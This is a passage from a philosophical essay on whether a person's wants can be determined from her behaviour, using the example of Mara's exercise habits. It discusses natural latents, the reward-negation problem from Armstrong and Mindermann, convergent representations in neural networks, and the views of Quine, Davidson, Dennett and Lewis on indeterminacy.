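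An observer with strong opinions could miss this. If he starts out 99% sure of reading A, his uncertainty is only about 0.08 bits, close to the figure for Carol's coin. That reading would then seem to satisfy redundancy approximately, even though he had learned nothing about it from her evenings. To tell whether the answer comes from the world or from the observer, we have to compare his uncertainty before and after he sees the evidence.

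### Wanting or avoiding

Suppose some richer set of facts about Mara did have a natural latent that we could express as a reward function *R*. Its negative, −*R*, would be just as natural, because anyone who knows one knows the other. If the parts of the system are independent given *R*, they are independent given −*R*, and any part that reveals one reveals both. The same is true of the negated pair that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

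A physicist could record the negative of the temperature without error, as long as she remembered that lower numbers meant hotter objects. Her choice of sign is only notation. Now suppose Priya calls one of Mara's states "wanting to exercise" and Sam calls the same state "hating exercise and doing what she hates". They agree about what causes the state and what it leads to, and each can translate the other's records perfectly. But their descriptions differ in more than notation, because Priya will lend Mara running shoes and Sam will hide them.

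So naturalness in this sense cannot distinguish wanting something from avoiding it. Nora's case suggests that Lewis's sense is no better, since a want and the opposite want are usually about equally simple.

We can exclude Sam's description with a very small piece of charity, the assumption that a want normally moves people toward what they want. Chalmers observes that we can easily imagine people who don't care about morality at all and, with a little more trouble, people who expect the future to be unlike the past. It is much harder to clearly imagine someone who systematically chooses the wrong means to her ends. He takes this as evidence that means-end rationality matters more than morality or induction to how we think about agents. I think he is right, and that most people would make this assumption without noticing. But it only rules out agents who mostly defeat their own purposes,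 so it leaves open that Mara might do so only when she is tired.

### Plans, remarks and brains

Her evenings are a narrow source of evidence, and a wider system may have latents that the evenings lack. Suppose many people exercise when rested and watch television when tired, and they fall into two equally large groups. People in one group sign up for classes, say the next morning that they wish they had gone, and have friends who describe them as giving in. None of this is true of the other group. The two groups' evenings look the same, but if a person's sign-ups correctly indicate her group 95% of the time, knowing them reduces the uncertainty about her group from 1 bit to about 0.29 bits.

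Wentworth and Lorell note that grouping observations into larger parts usually gives much better results. For example, sign-ups and remarks could form one part, and a brain measurement and friends' reports another. If each of the four is 95% reliable and errs independently, either part alone leaves only about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether someone belongs to the regretful group. Membership in that group is then close to a natural latent.

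This improves on the evenings because the two groups exist whatever the flatmate thinks about rationality, and he could discover them by gathering data. If Mara belongs to the regretful group, he has found something that ordinary people probably respond to when they say that someone wanted to go running and didn't manage it. By Lewis's standard, that would be a good candidate for what "wanted" means here.

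However, Mara's sign-ups and remarks are part of her policy, so all five accounts are still consistent with her being in the regretful group. They disagree about whether to call what its members share a want. There may also be one natural latent behind her plans and another behind her enjoyment, in which case finding them wouldn't tell the flatmate which to serve.

Which latent we find also depends on which parts of the world we compare. The theorem assumes that Priya and Sam have already agreed on the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who want to communicate could look for parts of the world that have natural latents and name those latents. They add that people would still have to do the hard work of matching words to latents. This is easy for "temperature", but matching "want" to a latent is much of what the interpreter was trying to do in the first place.

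### Do different minds settle on the same concepts?

Wentworth had earlier made a bolder suggestion in his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, very different learners will settle on the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured, and Wentworth argued that human values are probably among these concepts. Our values may look like an untidy collection of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, rather than a natural concept. Wentworth replied that trees are untidy products of evolution too, yet "tree" is a natural concept because it summarizes what we can learn from one tree about trees elsewhere. If human values are like this, a system that learns to predict people well will probably form a concept of these values without anyone having to define them.

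*Natural Latents* gives two reasons to expect such convergence. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts, so a system with limited capacity that has to predict one part from another will tend to use it. It is also the largest variable recoverable from every part, so a system that must not depend on any single observation will tend to keep track of it. Wentworth and Lorell present both as intuitive expectations and do not prove them.

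They also point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if babies had to consider every group of things a word might apply to. So they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. This is a good reply to the most extreme doubts about gavagai. It shows that humans share a sense of which groupings are likely, but humans also share a brain design, so this doesn't show whether a very different learner would agree.

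In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) examined the hypothesis and Wentworth's mathematics for it up to then. They separated claims about the world, such as that a small summary carries most of the information relevant far away, from claims about what minds will learn, which they thought the theorems didn't establish. They also objected that some results held only in an idealized limit, with no account of what happens when the conditions are only nearly met, and that there were few experiments. *Natural Latents* partly answers these objections with an exact definition and a theorem that allows for error. But the theorem shows only that Priya could calculate her latent from Sam's, not that Sam has any use for hers or that a mind will pick natural latents over other ones.

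Artificial neural networks allow a more direct test. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared networks trained separately, on different data and for different purposes. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. They also compared vision models with language models by giving one pictures and the other their captions, then checking whether each picture's nearest neighbors matched its caption's. Better language models agreed more with vision models. But the highest agreement was only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means all neighbors match. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise, or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

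Text models agree with one another much more closely. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn a piece of text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They learned to translate one model's lists into another's without seeing both models' lists for any one text. The translations reached a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct lists, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This would be impossible if the two models organized meanings in unrelated ways.

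These results make it more likely that separately trained systems share many concepts, perhaps including a concept of wanting. They are weaker evidence that nature singles out one account of what a person wants. Language models learn from what people write, and people often write that someone gave in, or didn't really want to go. A model that learned to call Mara's tired evenings lapses might have found a natural division among people, or it might have learned how we talk about them. To tell which, researchers would have to train a system on records of what people do, without anyone's explanations of why, and see whether it still formed a variable that matched our judgments about wants. Even then, the variable's sign would be undetermined, so someone would have to decide whether to read it as what Mara wants or what she avoids.

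## If several interpretations survive, is one of them true?

Suppose Mara's flatmate has done all he can. He has talked to her and her friends, studied her brain scan, and used a little charity to rule out the readings on which she wants nothing or mostly does what she hates. Readings A and B still fit equally well, but they differ on whether she wants to exercise when she is tired. Some philosophers have argued that in such cases one reading is true even if he has no way to tell which, others that neither is true, and others that both are true in some sense.

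### No fact, or one fact described twice

Quine says there is no fact of the matter, because he thinks a question has a factual answer only if the physical facts settle it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with temperature. Once we know the average kinetic energy of an object's molecules, we know its temperature, so there are facts about temperature. If all the physical facts about Mara are compatible with both A and B, then by the same standard there is no fact about whether she wants to exercise on a tired evening.

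Quine thought people could still have practical reasons, such as smoother conversation, to prefer one translation over another. Mara's flatmate was afraid of pestering her when she was content, or of standing by while she failed at something she cared about. But if Quine is right, neither description is true of her on tired evenings, so he can't make either mistake. He would need some other reason to hide the remote control, such as her health.

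Davidson accepted most of the indeterminacy that Quine described but denied that it makes thoughts any less real. He thought interpreting someone is like measuring weight. The numbers we use aren't parts of the things we weigh, and they differ between pounds and kilos, but a box that weighs twice as much as another does so on both scales. Similarly, an interpreter uses sentences of his own language to keep track of what someone else thinks, and Davidson thought more than one set of sentences could do this. The philosopher John Searle found it incomprehensible that two quite different interpretations could both be correct for one thought. Davidson replied that Searle was treating a thought as an object that the mind grasps, in which case different objects would have to mean different thoughts. He compared this to supposing that a yardstick changes when we call it 36 inches long.

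Davidson also used the comparison to explain how indeterminacy differs from underdetermination. Rival theories of physics that fit all the evidence, if there are any, contradict each other, but rival interpretations don't as long as each interpreter says which method he is using and applies it to everything the person says. Likewise, someone who reports temperatures in Fahrenheit has to say so and use that scale throughout.

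If we follow this advice, A and B no longer contradict each other, because Mara wants to exercise tonight relative to scale A but not relative to scale B. But her flatmate still has to decide what to do with the remote control, and his own sentences "Mara wants to exercise tonight" and "Mara wants to watch television tonight" don't mean the same thing. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, discusses a similar objection by the philosophers Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig. They argue that Davidson's view requires an interpreter to treat sentences of his own language as equivalent when he knows that they aren't.

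According to *Donald Davidson: Philosophy of Language*, Davidson took meaning to be the structure that all the competing interpretations have in common. A and B agree that Mara wants to exercise when she is rested, but they disagree about what she wants when she is tired. If only the common structure is real, there is no fact about what she wants when tired, and Davidson agrees with Quine on this one question.

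### Signal and noise

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) also accepted indeterminacy, but called the temperature comparison flawed because it leaves the two interpreters with nothing substantial to disagree about. He began with a picture of 900 dots, in which blocks of ten black dots alternate with blocks of ten white ones and a few dots have the wrong color. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, we can send a short description of the stripes and a list of the nine positions, at about ten bits each. Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, whether or not anyone has found that description.

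By this test, the pattern we describe when we talk about beliefs and desires is real. We can predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him, and nobody could do it by tracing light from the brick and signals through his nerves. Dennett used this against the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought that the pattern exists only in the eyes of its beholders, and noted that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see.

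Two people may find different patterns in the same dots. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple rule with many exceptions, while Brown uses a more complicated rule that has fewer exceptions but takes longer to apply. If they bet on the next dot, both can get rich, Brown by being right more often and Jones by placing more bets.

Suppose Brown and Jones both interpret a woman called Ella. They attribute much the same beliefs and desires to her, but sometimes expect her to do different things. Each makes 100 yes-or-no predictions. They agree on 80 and are right about 70 of those, and each is right about 10 of the remaining 20. So each is right 80 times, and if there is no pattern in their mistakes, neither can improve his account by studying them. Dennett held that there need be no deeper fact that makes one of them right, even if Brown correctly predicted that Ella would kill herself and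 Jones didn't. Jones can treat that failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner.

Some readers will feel that a suicide must be stronger evidence than a dinner order. Dennett agreed that the evidence would favor Brown in Ella's last moments, but said that only someone watching in much finer detail could have used it. A tie of this kind can last only if beliefs and desires are an idealized description of what people do, not structures in the brain.

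Mara's case is closer to one that Dennett put in a footnote, because A and B never predict different things. In the footnote, two people agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which steps are the errors. Dennett wrote that there is no answer to which program it really runs. Similarly, Mara's tired evenings are errors on A, while on B she makes no errors.

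Dennett didn't think that every account survives. An interpreter who denies that Ella meant to shoot herself may have to say that she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, which counts against his interpretation. The reading on which Mara wants nothing needs stories of this kind for almost everything she says. A and B don't, and Dennett doubted that further evidence must always decide between such readings. In a 2018 reply to the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed that one interpretation sometimes turns out much better in the end but warned against counting on it.

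When two patterns are equally good, Dennett let the observer choose between them on practical grounds. This works well for someone who wants to make predictions, since he can pick the pattern that is easier to use. But Mara's flatmate wants her to get what she wants, and he can't tell which interpretation serves that purpose better until he has chosen one.

Armstrong faces the same circle. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, he called the division into planner and reward a stance we take toward an agent, not a natural fact about the world. He said that Dennett takes such a stance to predict people, whereas Armstrong wants to extract their preferences in order to satisfy them. Kokotajlo was inclined to agree about the division but wasn't sure. If Armstrong is right, no planner-reward pair is the true one for Mara. Some pairs may still be better than others, but he can't say which without the normative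 assumptions that his theorem was meant to show we can't avoid.

Physicists also use very different descriptions of the same thing, such as particles at one scale and a continuous substance at another. Wallace (2024) thinks that Dennett's real patterns partly explain how such descriptions fit together, and that the rest of the explanation is that structure is more basic than the objects we describe. Someone could likewise treat Mara's policy as the structure and her wants and lapses as ways of describing it. That would explain why A and B both work, but it wouldn't help her flatmate choose between them.

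### Looking for a further fact

Realists expect some further fact to decide between A and B. Dennett's example of a realist is the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought that beliefs and desires are structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. On this view, people's behavior is like the striped picture, a perfect pattern partly covered by errors. Reading A has this form, since it says Mara has a steady want that fatigue obscures.

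Dennett replied that stripes can also arise without there ever having been a perfect version. He started with a picture in which black dots clustered loosely around five positions, with no edges anywhere. He then repeatedly applied a simple rule that made each dot match the majority of its near neighbors, and fairly sharp stripes appeared. He and the philosopher Paul Churchland suspected that language does something similar to our thoughts, because a complicated brain state has to be put into a few definite words. Mara's "I want to exercise every evening" might accurately report a steady want, or it might be a neat summary of something much less tidy.

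Nobody can settle this by argument alone. If neuroscientists found that people store their wants separately from whatever interferes with them, A would look much more plausible. Davidson claims that an interpreter's evidence covers all the facts about meaning. Gross suggests that psycholinguistics and neuroscience challenge this claim, because they provide evidence that neither an ordinary observer nor the speaker has. There might likewise be facts about wants that an interpreter's evidence doesn't cover. But the example of Mara's scan shows that a complete description of a mechanism can still leave open which part to call the want.

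Other realists look to conscious experience. It might help most in telling wanting from avoiding, where the structure of the world helped least. Longing for a run doesn't feel like dreading one, and someone who felt only longing would know that she wasn't dreading it. Experience is less useful for choosing between A and B. On a tired evening Mara may feel drawn to her running shoes and to the sofa at once. Both readings fit this, since the pull of the sofa is an obstacle on A and the stronger of two wants on B.

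Lewis accepted limited indeterminacy. He thought we should be suspicious of any method that supposedly settles whether "gavagai" applies to rabbits or to brief stages of rabbits. He wrote, "You can give their language a good grammar of either kind—and that's that" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But he refused to accept that radically different interpretations might all satisfy his principles perfectly.

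Mara's case doesn't test that refusal, because neither reading is perfect. On A she fails to act on what she wants, and on B some of her remarks about herself are false. Lewis allowed that imperfect compromises could tie, so he could accept that nothing makes either reading the right one. Byrne suggests that a perfectly informed interpreter faced with such a tie should say that the person *indeterminately* has the belief in question. Mara would then indeterminately want to exercise on tired evenings, much as a man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Most of what we say about her would still be plainly true.

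This indeterminacy is mild by Lewis's standards, since A and B are nearly identical as accounts of her mind. But her flatmate needs to know the very thing on which they differ, so a difference between two interpretations can be small and still matter a lot.

### When does the temperature comparison hold?

It doesn't matter whether we use Celsius or Fahrenheit, because we can convert any reading from one scale to the other and would act the same way on either. A heater set to 20°C behaves exactly like one set to 68°F. Only some of the rival accounts of what people want are equivalent in this way.

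| Two descriptions | Do they lead to the same advice? |
|---|---|
| 20°C and 68°F | Always |
| Mara's scores on reading B, and the same scores doubled | Always |
| Theo's two tables of rewards for the ferry | Until the ferry, or his patience, changes |
| Readings A and B | Only on rested evenings |
| A reward function and its negative | Only when all the options score the same |

The last row shows that being able to convert one interpretation into another isn't enough to make them equivalent. Negating a reward function is easier than converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it reverses the advice.

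Davidson could reply that a physicist who reverses the sign of her temperatures can also reverse her rules, and turn the heater on when the number is high. Sam, who describes Mara's state as hating exercise, could likewise help people get what they hate. He would then lend Mara running shoes, as Priya does, and "hate" would be his word for wanting. Davidson told interpreters to apply one method to everything, and that includes a helper's rules, since they contain the word "want". The sign flip does harm only when someone reverses the wants but keeps the rule that we should help people get what they want.

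The same treatment works less well for A and B. A flatmate who accepts B can restate the advice that follows from A in his own terms, as a rule that on tired evenings he should help Mara do what she wants when she is rested. He understands this rule but has no reason to follow it. Even if we insist that A and B describe the same facts, he and a flatmate who accepts A will still disagree about which rule to follow in helping her.

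Whether an indeterminacy is harmful therefore depends on what we want to do. The ambiguity from potential shaping is harmless when advising Theo under present conditions, but not when advising him after the right-hand pier closes. The choice between the gloomy and hopeful readings of Nora's job application makes no difference to an agent choosing among the offers for her, but it matters to a friend wondering how to break bad news. Davidson was right that an interpreter can often ignore rival interpretations, but he was mistaken if he thought the comparison with temperature could show in advance that this is safe for every purpose.

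### Acting without choosing

The flatmate might try to avoid deciding between A and B by acting only where they agree. Both favor exercise when Mara is rested, so he can encourage her to go. They disagree when she is tired, so he does nothing. But then she watches television, just as she would if he had accepted B. If A is correct, on three evenings in ten she misses a run that she wanted. The policy is cautious only in that any harm comes from her own habits and not from him.

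It also works only if he has already ruled out the odder readings. If he still allows the negatives of A and B, there is no kind of evening on which all the readings agree, so he can never help her.

Alternatively, he can look for an action that does reasonably well on either reading. Suppose that, whichever reading is correct, the better option on a tired evening is worth 1 more to Mara than the other. Hiding the remote control gets her to exercise. He could also invite her to run with him and drop the subject if she refuses. Suppose that being asked makes her 0.1 worse off and that she accepts seven times in ten. Both readings must account for her acceptances, since both fit everything she does. On A, company helps her overcome her fatigue. On B, she likes running in company very slightly more than television on the evenings she accepts, but the difference is too small to count here.

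| What he does on tired evenings | Average loss if A is correct | Average loss if B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the remote control | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves her alone | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin between these | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Invites her to run with him | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The invitation is never the best choice for someone who knows which reading is correct, but its worst case is the least bad. This is because it leaves the decision to Mara, so if reading B is correct, she hardly ever ends up doing something she doesn't want.

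The table assumes that a point on reading A is worth as much as a point on reading B, but nothing about Mara establishes this. We could multiply all her scores on A by 3, and her order of preferences on A and the resulting advice would stay the same. But if the flatmate thinks A and B equally likely, hiding the remote control now has an expected gain of ½ × 3 and an expected loss of ½ × 1, which were equal before the change. So a choice of unit that makes no difference within one reading can determine what he does when he combines two.

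He could require every reading to use the same range of scores, as Armstrong and Mindermann did with a range of −1 to 1. That would settle the calculation by assuming that Mara has the same amount at stake whichever reading is correct, which may well be false. If A is correct, missing a run may be a small disappointment, but if she is exhausted and wants only to rest, being made to run may be miserable.

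The invitation is also not safe on every reading. On the reading called C earlier, Mara hates exercise and runs because she feels guilty. If guilt also makes her accept seven invitations in ten, she loses 1 on each of those runs, and her average loss is 0.8. Without the invitations, she would have lost nothing on those evenings. The flatmate's compromise is a good one only if he was right to exclude C, which he did by assuming that people mostly do what they want.
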